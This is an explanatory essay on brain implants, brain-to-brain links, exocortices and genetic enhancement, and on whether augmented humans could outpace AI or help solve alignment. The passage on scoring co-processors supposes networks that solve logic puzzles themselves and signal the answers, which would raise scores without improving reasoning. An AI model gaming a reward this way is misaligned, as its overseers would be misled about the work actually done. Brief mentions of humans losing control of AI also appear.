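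Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues (2014), in *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from India to France. The sender imagined moving their hands for a one and their feet for a zero. A magnetic pulse over the receiver's visual cortex then produced a flash for a one and no flash for a zero. The team encoded each word in 20 bits and sent them seven times to allow error correction. Across the whole link, 11% of bits were wrong in the first transmission and 4% in the second, but both words arrived correctly. The link carried about two bits a minute, so each word took over an hour. Ordinary speech, at about 13 bits a second, is roughly 400 times as fast.

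Five pairs of people played a guessing game in *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind*. One person had an object in mind, and the other asked three yes-or-no questions to identify it from eight possibilities. The first person answered by looking at one of two lights flickering at different rates, and EEG detected which one. A flash in the questioner's vision meant yes. The questioners identified the object in 72% of games, compared with 18% when the researchers secretly disabled the link. At 72%, each game conveyed about 1.4 bits after allowing for errors, whereas three spoken answers would have conveyed all three bits.

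The receivers in the last two experiments had to notice a flash and remember what it meant, so they were reading a code. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Non-invasive transmission of sensorimotor information in humans*, stimulated the receiver's touch cortex with ultrasound instead of magnetic pulses, but also conveyed only a choice between left and right. Electrodes inside the brain could send more signals, but the receiver would still have to learn their meaning. Proposals for millions of links between brains assume that two brains could learn to interpret each other's activity directly.

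Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in October 2006, may be the nearest natural example of a direct link between brains. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects the thalamuses of their separate brains. Their family says that one can sometimes taste what the other is eating or see what she is looking at. When they were small, doctors covered one girl's eyes, flashed a light at the other, and reportedly recorded a response from the visual part of the first girl's brain. This suggests some sensory signals cross the bridge. But very few measurements have been published, and none establish how much information crosses or whether the twins can share a line of reasoning. The twins have also had their connection since before birth, whereas two adults with an implant would have to learn to use theirs.

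## Proposals to add artificial cortex or new wiring to the brain

Several people have proposed building a connection like the Hogan twins' bridge of tissue. Some would use it to join two people's brains, others to join distant parts of one brain or to attach artificial cortex. Unlike a speech implant, such a device would take part in a healthy person's reasoning. Estimates of the number of connections needed range from a few thousand to hundreds of millions.

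### An exocortex that learns alongside the brain

Sotala and Valpola begin with the effects of surgically cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, to control severe epilepsy. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, describe a classic test of these "split-brain" patients. The word "hot" appears on the patient's left, so it reaches only the right hemisphere, while "dog" appears on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog" and never mentions a hot dog, but draws a fire with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls.

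Sotala and Valpola interpret this as one mind becoming two, and infer that connecting two brains with enough fibres would turn two minds into one. An economist joined to a physicist could notice a parallel between their subjects that neither would have known to ask about. But the merged pair would probably have only one focus of attention, so Sotala and Valpola prefer to give each person an exocortex, which could eventually follow several trains of thought at once and connect to other people's exocortices. As the person's own cortex aged, the exocortex could gradually take over its work.

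Their design depends on three assumptions. One is that most of the cortex runs variations of a single algorithm, so engineers would not have to work out hundreds of different ones. They cite experiments in which the auditory cortex of ferrets, which they misidentify as kittens, learned to process signals from the eyes. They also say that adults can learn to see through a tongue display, but the study they cite was, judging by its title, about keeping the head steady. The ferret experiments provide little evidence about the prefrontal cortex, which an exocortex for reasoning would have to imitate. Even if there is only one algorithm, engineers would still have to find out what it is.

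Proposals for an exocortex, or artificial cortex, also assume that neuroscientists understand attention well enough to build a device that takes part in it. They rely on a theory called "biased competition". Suppose you are looking for your keys on a cluttered table. In each visual area, cells that represent the keys compete with cells that represent the mug and the phone. Areas that hold your goal strengthen the cells for the keys, and areas where those cells are winning strengthen them elsewhere, until most of the cortex represents the same object. An exocortex would become part of the mind if it followed the same rules and had enough connections with the cortex for each to influence which object wins in the other.

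Computer simulations based on this theory have reproduced many features of attention, and split-brain patients show that brain areas need connections to act together. But to decide a competition between patterns of activity, the exocortex would have to strengthen one pattern without strengthening the others, whereas current electrodes excite whichever cells are nearby. The theory also leaves most of reasoning unexplained, because it covers only how a brain selects what to think about.

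The remaining assumption is that the cortex already moves information from one area to another, and so could move it into an exocortex. New memories depend on the hippocampus at first and later on the cortex, and people do not notice the shift. People who lose parts of their cortex gradually can also compensate with what remains. Sotala and Valpola expect a brain and an exocortex to take at least days, and more likely months or years, to learn to work together.

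Experiments with adults give less reason for confidence. The hand areas of amputees' brains kept their maps of the missing hand for decades, although neighbouring areas could have used the space. Memories move from the hippocampus to the cortex along pathways that evolved for the purpose, and nobody has shown a memory moving into a device. Sotala and Valpola describe as a first step towards an exocortex an experiment in which rats learned to adjust the output of their motor cortex using feedback delivered to their visual cortex. The experiment shows that rats can use a two-way connection to a device, but they can also do this without an implant, by pressing a lever and watching a light.

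### Wires between distant parts of the brain

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about ways to increase human intelligence, described a simpler device in *Prosthetic connectivity* (2022). One electrode detects when a neuron fires, a wire carries the signal across the brain, and another electrode excites neurons at the far end. No computer has to interpret the signal, so engineers would not need to know how the brain reasons. The proposal relies on the neurons learning to use the new connections.

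Benson-Tilsen argues that a lack of room for wiring limited the brain's evolution. More than half of the main part of the human brain is white matter, the long fibres between areas, and fast fibres have to be thick. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* supports this premise. Larger brains have more neurons, but each neuron has about as many connections as in a smaller brain, because there is no space for more. If 10 billion neurons each have 10,000 connections, the chance that a neuron connects to any particular other neuron is about one in a million. Metal wires might be thinner and faster, though Benson-Tilsen is unsure about the thickness.

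More wiring would not necessarily make people more intelligent, even though a shortage of space limited how much of it evolved. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that adults may already have all the connections they can use. Sparse wiring may even be helpful. Hilgetag and Zikopoulos (2022), in *The highways and byways of the brain*, mention the idea that it keeps signals separate and stable. Some epilepsy patients have fewer seizures after surgeons cut the corpus callosum, so extra long-range connections could plausibly make seizures more likely.

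Strengthening existing links might take millions of wires, but Benson-Tilsen thinks tens of thousands could be enough to join areas with hardly any direct connection. For example, the prefrontal cortex could send signals to the visual cortex, so that people could "see" patterns in their own thinking. Or the motor cortex could send signals to the prefrontal cortex, so that people could assemble thoughts with the circuits they use for complicated movements.

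The first idea has some basis, because the visual cortex of people born blind responds to language and arithmetic. But those people's brains developed without sight. In a sighted adult, electrical current in the visual cortex produces spots of light, so someone with this implant would probably see flashes while thinking. They might learn what some of the flashes meant, but the flashes would only represent thoughts they were already having.

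Benson-Tilsen also suggests linking two people, which might need fewer connections because both brains can already think. *Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy*, a 2026 essay, describes how such a link might be trained. A computer model would first learn how each person's brain responds to known sights and sounds, then learn to predict what the person is about to say or write. A shared translator would connect the pair, who would talk for months while also trying to send their thoughts directly. By talking, they could find errors, such as when one person thought of a particular molecule and the other received the idea of caffeine instead.

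The essay gives telepathy about a 45% chance of failing entirely, even with suitable hardware, and treats psychosis as a main risk. The hardware would need about a million times the resolution of a 256-electrode implant. The evidence is also limited. A reader pointed out that the study cited for predicting speech before it happens only involved identifying which of ten short phrases a person was about to say. That is far easier than translating a new idea. Accuracy was 45% before the person spoke and 68% during speech.

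### Simulated columns

Nathan Helm-Burger, an AI safety researcher who had spent several years studying intelligence enhancement, replied to Benson-Tilsen with a third proposal. The cortex contains small vertical groups of 80 to 100 neurons called microcolumns. Helm-Burger thinks they behave so predictably that a small artificial neural network, with perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 adjustable numbers, could stand in for each one. A computer could run a great many of these networks and exchange signals with the brain through about six implants in areas important for thinking. Each implant would have 1,000 to 10,000 connections, so today's hardware might be enough.

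Helm-Burger suggests enlarging only the part of the cortex that a skill depends on, rather than the whole brain. Mathematics, for example, might depend mainly on about 5% of the cortex, and the computer could provide ten times as much tissue for that part. The cortex has 16 billion neurons in roughly 180 million microcolumns, so 5% is 9 million microcolumns, and ten times that is 90 million. Simulating them would take between 0.9 trillion and 9 trillion adjustable numbers. Computers can run a network of that size, but it would be as large as a very large AI model.

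Helm-Burger guesses that the method, if it works at all, would improve a person's ability by at least seven standard deviations within about a month. That would take an average person to a level that fewer than one in 700 billion people would reach naturally. The guess is based on the observation that people's abilities vary with fairly small differences in brain volume. But brain volume is only loosely related to intelligence, and someone born with a larger brain has also grown up with it. These natural differences are therefore weak evidence for how much an adult would gain from ten times as much simulated tissue, connected through a few thousand electrodes.

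### Six thousand fibres or 250 million?

Sotala and Valpola base their estimate on the corpus callosum, which has 200 to 250 million fibres. They expect that merging minds would require a similar order of magnitude of connections, "probably at least millions". Helm-Burger uses a much smaller number from Rosen and Halgren's (2022) *An estimation of the absolute number of axons indicates that human cortical*.

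Brain scans can trace bundles of fibres and show which are larger, but they cannot count the fibres. Rosen and Halgren estimated the counts by calibrating scans against the corpus callosum, the bundle that connects the two hemispheres. Microscopy shows that it has about 370,000 fibres per square millimetre. Its average cross-section in 1,065 people was 689 square millimetres, which gives roughly 260 million fibres. The same people's scans showed about half as many traced lines crossing the callosum, so each line stood for about two fibres. Rosen and Halgren then divided the cortex into 360 areas and applied this ratio to the connections between them. The median connection had only about 6,200 fibres between areas in the same hemisphere and about 1,300 between areas in opposite hemispheres.

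The estimate is probably right to within a factor of ten, so the true median could be from several hundred to tens of thousands. A second analysis of the scans produced even lower figures. Hilgetag and Zikopoulos compare the result to finding that a supposed highway network is mostly footpaths. They caution that the ratio from the neatly ordered callosum may not hold for more tangled bundles.

The median link size is a poor guide to how well connected an area is, because a few links are much larger than the rest. Rosen and Halgren estimate that about 2.43 billion fibres run between different areas. Each fibre has two ends, so the 360 areas have an average of 13.5 million fibre ends each. About half of the fibres connect neighbouring areas.

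The right figure therefore depends on what the device is supposed to be. A new cable between two existing areas might need only thousands of connections. A new area that worked like the others might need millions. The table applies the 5.2-year doubling time for electrodes, starting from 1,000 at the end of 2026:

| What the implant would match | Connections | Doublings | Reached by about |
|---|---|---|---|
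| Median link between two areas in one hemisphere | 6,200 | 2.6 | 2041 |
| Link between two core language areas | 58,000 | 5.9 | 2057 |
| Low end of Sotala and Valpola's estimate | 1 million | 10 | 2079 |
| All the links of an average area | 13.5 million | 13.7 | 2098 |
| The corpus callosum | 250 million | 17.9 | 2120 |

Surgeons could meet the first row's standard without waiting until 2041, because six implants the size of Neuralink's already provide about 6,100 electrodes. Nobody now alive is likely to see a working device if it has to meet the last row's standard. Benson-Tilsen's wires would need an electrode at each end, which doubles the number of electrodes and adds about five years to each date.

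Even the first row is optimistic, because an electrode is a poor substitute for a fibre. A fibre branches and connects to particular cells, and the brain can strengthen or weaken each connection separately. Hilgetag and Zikopoulos suggest that a few fibres can have a large effect if they come from especially large neurons, form very effective connections or attach close to the body of the receiving cell. Local circuits may then amplify the signal. An electrode might also benefit from this amplification, but it would lack the fibre's precisely placed connections.

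### A centimetre of callosum

One epilepsy patient provides a better test of how many fibres two hemispheres need. His surgeon meant to cut the whole callosum but had to stop because of a problem with a nearby artery, leaving about a centimetre intact at the back. That part mainly connects visual areas, so Bekir and colleagues expected the patient to be able to combine what he saw on the left and right, but not what he felt on each side.

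Six years after the operation, he showed no sign of a split brain. When the researchers touched a finger on one hand, he could indicate the matching finger on the other hand 10 times out of 10. Three patients with a completely cut callosum managed 3 out of 8, 4 out of 30 and 0 out of 3. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues) found that only complete cuts severely disrupted the coordination of activity between the hemispheres. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports evidence that signals in the man's brain were taking unusual routes from the front to the back, perhaps to cross at the surviving strip.

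This is encouraging for new wiring. An adult's brain seems to have rerouted several kinds of information through a small connection, which gives some support to Sotala and Valpola's third assumption. This rerouting may have taken time, since some patients with similar operations still had partial deficits when researchers tested them within months. But at least one of those patients may also have had fewer fibres left, and nobody tested this man soon after his operation, so he may never have had a deficit.

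The surviving strip was small for a callosum, but if it was a centimetre long and half a centimetre thick, it contained about 18 million fibres, thousands of times as many connections as any implant provides. The tests required far fewer. Identifying one finger out of five takes only about 2.3 bits, so the tests cannot show how many fibres two hemispheres need to reason together, and the researchers do not know the minimum. The hemispheres had also worked together for 22 years before the operation, whereas an exocortex or a second person's brain would have no such history with the brain it joined.

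### What should the computer compute?

Even if engineers had all the connections they wanted, they would still have to decide what any computer in the design should do with the signals. Benson-Tilsen sees no convincing case that any program would make a connected brain much better at solving philosophical problems. Helm-Burger replies that nobody has really tried, because researchers have mostly put implants in sensory and motor areas to restore lost functions. That is a fair point, although memory implants have reached areas much more closely involved in thinking and have not raised anyone's performance above the healthy range.

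One possible answer is to train the program together with the brain. Rao (2018), in *Towards Neural Co-Processors for the Brain*, proposed connecting the brain to artificial neural networks that adjust themselves to improve its performance at some task. One network learns to predict how a pattern of stimulation will affect performance, and another learns to choose the stimulation that works best. Engineers do not have to understand the brain's code, but they need a way to score the results. *Neural Co-Processors for Restoring Brain Function* (2022) explored the method in a computer simulation of grasping, where a score is easy to define.

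Good reasoning is much harder to score. Researchers could reward the networks when someone solved more logic puzzles, but the networks might solve the puzzles themselves and signal the answers, raising the person's score without improving their reasoning. Researchers might not be able to score answers to unsolved problems until years later.

Another approach is to train a network to predict the brain's own activity. Benson-Tilsen suggests feeding the brain predictions of what some of its neurons will do up to five seconds later. *research direction be the agi you want to see in the world* proposes a network that learns to predict neural activity and write its predictions into the brain, which could also gradually copy a mind into a computer. But perfect predictions would only give people thoughts they were about to have anyway. They might think faster, which would be Vinge's "weak superhumanity",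 but there is no obvious reason they would think better.

Benson-Tilsen also suggests passing brain signals through many different mathematical functions and letting the brain learn which results are useful. The brain would have to recognise useful results without the immediate rewards that helped the monkeys learn unfamiliar patterns of activity.

### Tissue that arrives too late

A child's brain spends many years learning to use its own cortex. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, doubts that implants could greatly enhance developed adult brains, because much of the variation in people's abilities arises during early brain development. If using an exocortex requires a similar period of learning, an adult's brain may no longer be capable of it.

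Sotala and Valpola reply that engineers could keep part of the exocortex plastic, or keep adding new areas that were ready to specialise. This would solve half of the problem, because by their own account the cortex also has to learn what the exocortex's signals mean, and it would still be an adult cortex. A plastic exocortex could do more of the adapting, as speech decoders do, but those decoders learn from confirmed sentences, which a half-formed idea would not provide.

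Benson-Tilsen also considers connecting the brain to living neurons in a dish, which might adapt better than electronics. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) uses a mathematical model to compare adding computers with adding lab-grown brain tissue. The model assumes that only brain tissue can make decisions that count as the person's own. Connecting a computer can therefore increase a person's capacity for such decisions only up to a limit set by the brain. Adding tissue can increase it further, but with a growing risk to the person's identity. The model uses no data, so these conclusions depend on its assumptions.

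Lab-grown tissue would also have to be organised. Helm-Burger expects disordered tissue to work much worse than ordinary cortex, and warns that wrongly connected neurons can do more harm than missing ones. The mice that learned to use grafted neurons show that brains can use some new tissue, but their grafts served only as a connection and did not have to improve thinking.

### Bostrom's dilemma

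Nick Bostrom objects that extra input is of little use to a brain that cannot interpret it any faster. This objection would apply even if all these engineering problems were solved. Interpretation involves almost all of the brain, so a large gain in intelligence would require what Bostrom calls a "whole brain prosthesis". But an artificial system that can do the work of a whole brain is already a human-level AI, and it could run just as well in an ordinary computer, without surgery.

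A small exocortex may offer little that a screen and keyboard do not, while one large enough to transform someone's thinking may be able to think without them. For example, if 90 million of Helm-Burger's simulated columns could do mathematics while attached to a brain, it might not take much more to make them do it alone. Shulman raises a similar problem for attempts to copy a human brain, because engineers who understood the algorithms of cortical columns could build a brain-inspired AI before anyone had copied a particular person's mind.

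Benson-Tilsen's plain wires avoid the dilemma because all the thinking still happens in living brains. But this also means their only benefit is better communication between neurons, and nobody knows how much that would help.

Defenders of hybrids reply that engineers will probably not learn to replace every part of the brain at once. For a time, artificial versions of some parts could be better than the originals while others are much worse. A person with the good artificial parts would then outperform both an unaided person and a complete machine. Something similar happened in chess, where for some years a competent player with a laptop could beat both the best human players and much more powerful computers.

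The reply shows a gap in Bostrom's argument, since a device can do part of the brain's work without being able to do all of it. But the chess players used a screen and a keyboard, and their partnership with the program worked because the two could take turns. An implant would be worth the surgery only if brain and device had to exchange unfinished thoughts many times a second, and if the brain could do something that engineers could not yet build a machine to do. The hybrid would lose its advantage once engineers could build such a machine.

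## Whether augmented people could reach superhuman intelligence before machines

If machines will eventually be able to think as well as any hybrid of brain and computer, augmentation matters only if it arrives before those machines or offers something they cannot. People have been guessing for about seventy years which will come first.

### From intelligence amplifiers to implants

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist Ashby (1956) cited test results showing few people with IQs above 150 and nobody above 200. He concluded that waiting for another Archimedes was hopeless, and likened it to the Romans trying to breed stronger slaves. Physical work became easier only when the steam engine gave people a source of power other than their own muscles. A workman who can supply a tenth of a horsepower may control a thousand horsepower, and amplifying intelligence by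 the same ratio would turn an IQ of 100 into an IQ of a million.

Ashby thought intelligence meant selecting the right answer from many wrong ones. If you decide to phone a plumber named Green instead of one named Brown, you make a one-bit choice. A secretary who then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a 15.6-bit choice. Ashby's amplifier was a machine that could do the secretary's part on a much larger scale, trying possibilities at random until one met the conditions a person had set. Since the machine would do nearly all the selecting, it was closer to AI than to an augmented person.

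In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) expected a closer partnership between people and computers. He had logged his own work and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, for example by plotting graphs or hunting for information. A computer could do this preparation while the person chose the questions and judged the answers. Licklider hoped that brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly", but accepted that machines would eventually outdo the brain by themselves. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do so in militarily important problem-solving before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

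In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their tools, language and methods. He doubted that a lack of intelligence was what held people back. In one of his examples, an architect designs a building on a screen, and the computer works out that a window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart planned to make the quickest gains first, then use them to make the next ones. He expected improvements as large as those in travel since the days of horses and sailing boats.

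Most of Vinge's suggestions in 1993 were of this kind too, such as portable computers and chess tournaments for teams of people and programs. He also considered connecting computers directly to the brain, but warned that simply sticking a grid of high-bandwidth receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it". He thought it might work better if the grid were in place while the brain was forming, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos. The ferret experiments support his caution. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

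Screens, keyboards and networks have since provided much of what these four writers wanted. Users had to learn new skills, but they did not need brain implants.

### The case for starting with people

Vinge thought augmentation would be easier than AI because a human brain already works. Engineers could build on common sense and curiosity without first having to explain them. This is a good reason to expect small improvements to be easier than building a mind from nothing, but a weaker reason to expect the same of large ones, because making a big change to a working system usually requires understanding how it works.

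A second advantage is that augmented people would start with human values. Making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend is called the alignment problem. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page recruiting biotechnology researchers, describes humans as "pre-aligned" because they share basic motivations and can usually follow one another's reasoning.

Vinge had also hoped that augmentation would be safer, but ended up unsure. One of his reviewers pointed out that it could create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than one descended from animals that competed with teeth and claws. Any safety advantage also depends on how much of the thinking the person still does. If an exocortex did most of it, the human values in the original brain might have little influence.

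Augmented people could also do the next round of research better. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and so on. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, a 2014 reading-group post on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, someone replaced "machine" with "person" in Good's argument and asked whether it still worked. One reader replied that even a person far cleverer than anyone alive would not have time to master every field. Another imagined a wasp that was a genius among wasps but still could not build a computer.

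Time is a more basic problem. If each round of improvement means raising a new generation, five rounds would take about a century. Implants could be faster, but each round would still require new surgery and time for people to learn to use the devices.

### The case against

If a simple change could make people much more intelligent without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. Enthusiasts call this Algernon's law, after the mouse in the story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically enhanced intelligence does not last.

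Benson-Tilsen, who proposed wiring distant parts of the brain together, accepts the law but points out several exceptions. Our ancestors often went hungry, so a brain that burned much more energy would have been a serious disadvantage, but most people who wanted one today could eat more. Evolution favours changes that leave more descendants, so it would have eliminated a gain in intelligence that slightly reduced fertility, but people might welcome one. No animal could grow metal wires or a radio. Everyone also carries some slightly harmful mutations that natural selection has not yet removed, and *SRG 4* mentions the idea of "spell-checking" a genome to correct them.

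Algernon's law is therefore a reason to expect little from pills or gentle stimulation. It does not rule out implants, which use materials that were not available to evolution, but it is not evidence that they will work.

Brains are also much harder to experiment on than software. Engineers can copy an AI model, change the copy, test it overnight and delete it if it is worse. Even if an implant made one person much more intelligent, the next person would still need an operation and months of training, whereas an improved AI model can run on thousands of computers as soon as it is ready.

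In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) combined several of these points in a comparison with flight. He expected building a 747 from scratch to be easier than enlarging a bird or attaching jet engines to one. A bird's parts work together at a bird's size, and anyone who understood flight well enough to rebuild the bird could build an aeroplane instead. Similarly, the parts of a brain are delicately balanced, and a large change to one of them could drive a person mad.

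Yudkowsky's prediction has held up better than his reasoning. He assumed that engineers on either route would first have to understand intelligence, but AI companies have trained very capable models without understanding in much detail how they work. Training requires a great many attempts and a way to score the results, and both are far easier to get with software than with a living brain.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar comparison on the If Anyone Builds It website. They write that a cyborg horse could in principle keep up with a racing car, but that even someone who started building one two to twenty years before the first mass-market car would not have finished by the time the car appeared. The comparison is only about which comes first, so it leaves open whether augmentation will eventually work.

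### How fast each route is moving

In 1960, Licklider cited a program that proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students and made similar mistakes. By December 2026, AI was solving mathematical problems that had stumped the most capable people for decades.

AI also seems to have entered the feedback loop that Engelbart wanted for people, in which each improvement helps produce the next. Companies now use AI systems to write code and run experiments for the next generation of AI systems, while no implant yet helps anyone design a better implant.

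AI progress is probably harder on tasks with no clear measure of success. A computer can check a proof, but nobody can quickly check whether a research question was worth asking. AI can therefore be superhuman at some kinds of thinking while people can still contribute to others.

Implants have not improved human thinking nearly as much. Nobody has shown that an implant improves a healthy person's reasoning, and even memory implants have not raised anyone's memory above the healthy range.

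Some forecasts nevertheless leave a good deal of time for augmentation. According to *SRG 4*, AI experts in 2014 tended to expect human-level AI around the middle of the century.

AI may surpass people in most kinds of thinking before that date. If human-level AI has to match people at everything, a single difficult kind of work could delay it for years. The forecast is also twelve years old, and such predictions have a poor record. One reader of *SRG 4* recalled a study by Armstrong and Sotala in which most experts who made public predictions expected human-level AI within 15 to 20 years, regardless of when they were writing.

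Even if the slower forecasts for machines are right, implants would have to improve much faster than they have so far for augmented people to reach superhuman intelligence before machines do. At the recent rate, an implant with a million electrodes would arrive around 2079, almost thirty years after mid-century. Machines therefore seem much more likely to be first, unless governments stop their development or another kind of augmentation works sooner.

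### Children with better genes

Benson-Tilsen dismisses BCIs as "weaksauce" because nobody knows what the attached computer should do to improve a person's thinking, though he finds connections between brains more promising. He thinks germline engineering, which means choosing or changing the genes a child is born with, is the method that will work. Researchers have already found many gene variants that are slightly more common in people with high IQs. It would be enough to combine many of these variants in one embryo, without knowing how each one affects the brain.

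Bostrom also discusses iterated embryo selection as one way to do this. Researchers would turn cells from the best of a group of embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and select again. Repeating these steps would fit many generations of breeding into a short period in the laboratory. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thought genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

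Benson-Tilsen's estimate uses a genetic score, which adds up the effects of many variants. If the score has a correlation of r with IQ, and selection produces an embryo s standard deviations above average on the score, the expected gain is

gain in IQ points = 15 × r × s

since one standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. Current scores explain about 12% of the variation in IQ. The correlation is the square root of that, or about 0.35, which Benson-Tilsen rounds down to a third. He thinks that some methods could reach ten standard deviations on the score. The gain would then be 15 × ⅓ × 10, or 50 points.

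That would be an enormous change for a population, but it would not turn an average embryo into a superhuman adult. If IQs follow a bell curve, about one person in 2,300 already scores 150 or more, or roughly 3.5 million people worldwide. Benson-Tilsen's goal is seven standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of about 205, which is just beyond the point where Ashby found nobody. Reaching it would take a better genetic predictor, stronger selection or parents who were already exceptional.

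The calculation also assumes that a pattern found among ordinary people holds far outside the tested range. Some readers of *SRG 4* worried that the effect of one variant depends on which others a person has. Others replied that adding up the effects of individual variants accounts for most of the inherited variation. That is true within the normal range, but no known person is ten standard deviations above average on a score that sums these effects.

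The main technical obstacle is that an embryo needs the right chemical marks on its DNA, which control which genes are active as it develops. Researchers do not yet know how to reliably give an engineered cell these marks. There are also ethical objections because the child cannot consent, and Benson-Tilsen expects this approach to be the most politically contentious.

Even if all this were solved, the children would need about twenty years to grow up. To be 20 in 2050, they would have to be born by 2030.

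Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid that wait, but Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that it could raise intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations. Many of the relevant genes are active only in childhood, and adults are past the periods when the brain learns most easily. This loss of plasticity also makes it hard for an adult brain to adapt to an exocortex. Germline engineering changes the brain before it develops, so its prospects do not depend on whether adult brains can adapt to new hardware.

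### Overtaking AI, merging with it, or making it safe

People who favour augmentation want it for different reasons, and the slow progress of implants matters more for some of these than for others.

The most ambitious aim of augmentation is for people to stay ahead of AI, or catch up with it. Yudkowsky and Soares support augmentation but reject this aim outright. They point out that if an implant let someone download experiences and control ten computers at once, an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers. A better connection between a brain and a machine doesn't speed up the brain itself, while the machine can keep getting faster.

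Others hope to merge with AI instead of competing with it. Musk talks of symbiosis, and OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs. *We have to Upgrade*, the essay that Shulman criticised in 2023, presents BCIs as one of the most neglected ways to work on AI safety. It estimated that human-level AI was three or four years away and that people would lose control of it two or three years later, leaving about six years to upgrade. A shorter deadline strengthens the motive for merging but makes it less likely that the technology will be ready. At the usual rate, the number of electrodes in an implant would little more than double in six years.

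A merged system would not have to beat AI, because AI would be part of it. One reader of *SRG 4* argued that people working with ever better AI would have no weak areas, since each could cover for the other, and that such teams could keep AI under control. Another replied that most of the intelligence would then come from the AI. Both may be right for a time. For instance, if experts are better than AI at choosing which questions to study, a team can gain from including them. But they can type their opinions, and their contribution will shrink if AI learns to choose questions as well as they do. An implant would need to add something that ordinary teamwork does not, and Bostrom objects that a device capable of that might make the brain unnecessary.

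The third aim, which Yudkowsky and Soares support, requires only a few people who are intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book, argues that the problem is probably solvable but that present researchers are nowhere near solving it. It adds that when people believe they have a solution, their belief is not good evidence that they do, because they are not yet intelligent enough. More intelligent researchers might be better at noticing when they are wrong.

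This plan needs time, so Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development to stop first. In a debate titled *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, one participant argued that the right combination of existing human genes could produce people far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. A critic accepted the genetic argument but could barely see how to get a ban on advanced AI, let alone one that would restrain reckless developers for ten or twenty years.

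Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for gaining time by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Under the plan, the United States and China would make a verified deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, after a cautious decade of work on the alignment problem. Even then, a child born in 2027 would be only 13 when superintelligence arrived.

Augmented people might also make matters worse if many of them went to work building more powerful AI. Benson-Tilsen, who blogs as tsvibt, considers this objection in the essay *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is human intelligence amplification, and X-risk is existential risk). He accepts that some would do this, but offers several reasons to expect a benefit overall.

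One reason to think that greater human intelligence would reduce the danger from AI is a thought experiment called the reversal test. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the danger. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so raising it should probably help. Another reason is that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones, just as healing a patient by surgery takes more knowledge than cutting the patient open. Careful thought is even more valuable if the first attempt at a very powerful AI could kill everyone, because its makers could not learn by trial and error. Benson-Tilsen also expects more intelligent AI researchers to recognise the danger sooner and stop.

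The last point is doubtful, because many extremely able people already build AI even though they know the critics' arguments. They may disagree about the danger, or think a rival will go ahead if they do not. Greater intelligence could settle some of the disagreements but would not remove the rivalry. The reversal test also does not account for timing. A slow, general rise in intelligence might make the world safer, while a sudden rise among a few researchers at one company might mainly help that company move faster.

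### Could brain research speed up AI?

Scientists who wanted to load knowledge into a brain would have to learn how the brain represents it. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that AI researchers could use a partial answer before the scientists finished their project. Benson-Tilsen has a similar worry about simulating whole brains, because even a partly successful simulation could be a major advance in AI and its size would not be limited by a skull. Vinge saw the same overlap in 1993 but welcomed it, since progress in either field would often be useful in the other.

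The risk depends on the method. To build an exocortex, designers would have to work out how the cortex learns, which AI developers might also want to know. Connecting brain areas with plain wires would reveal less. Germline engineering would reveal the least, because engineers can copy existing gene variants without learning how they make people more intelligent.

AI could also help to augment people. It already decodes speech from brain signals, and more capable systems might design better electrodes or discover how the cortex works. In that case, machines might reach superhuman intelligence first and then help people reach it.
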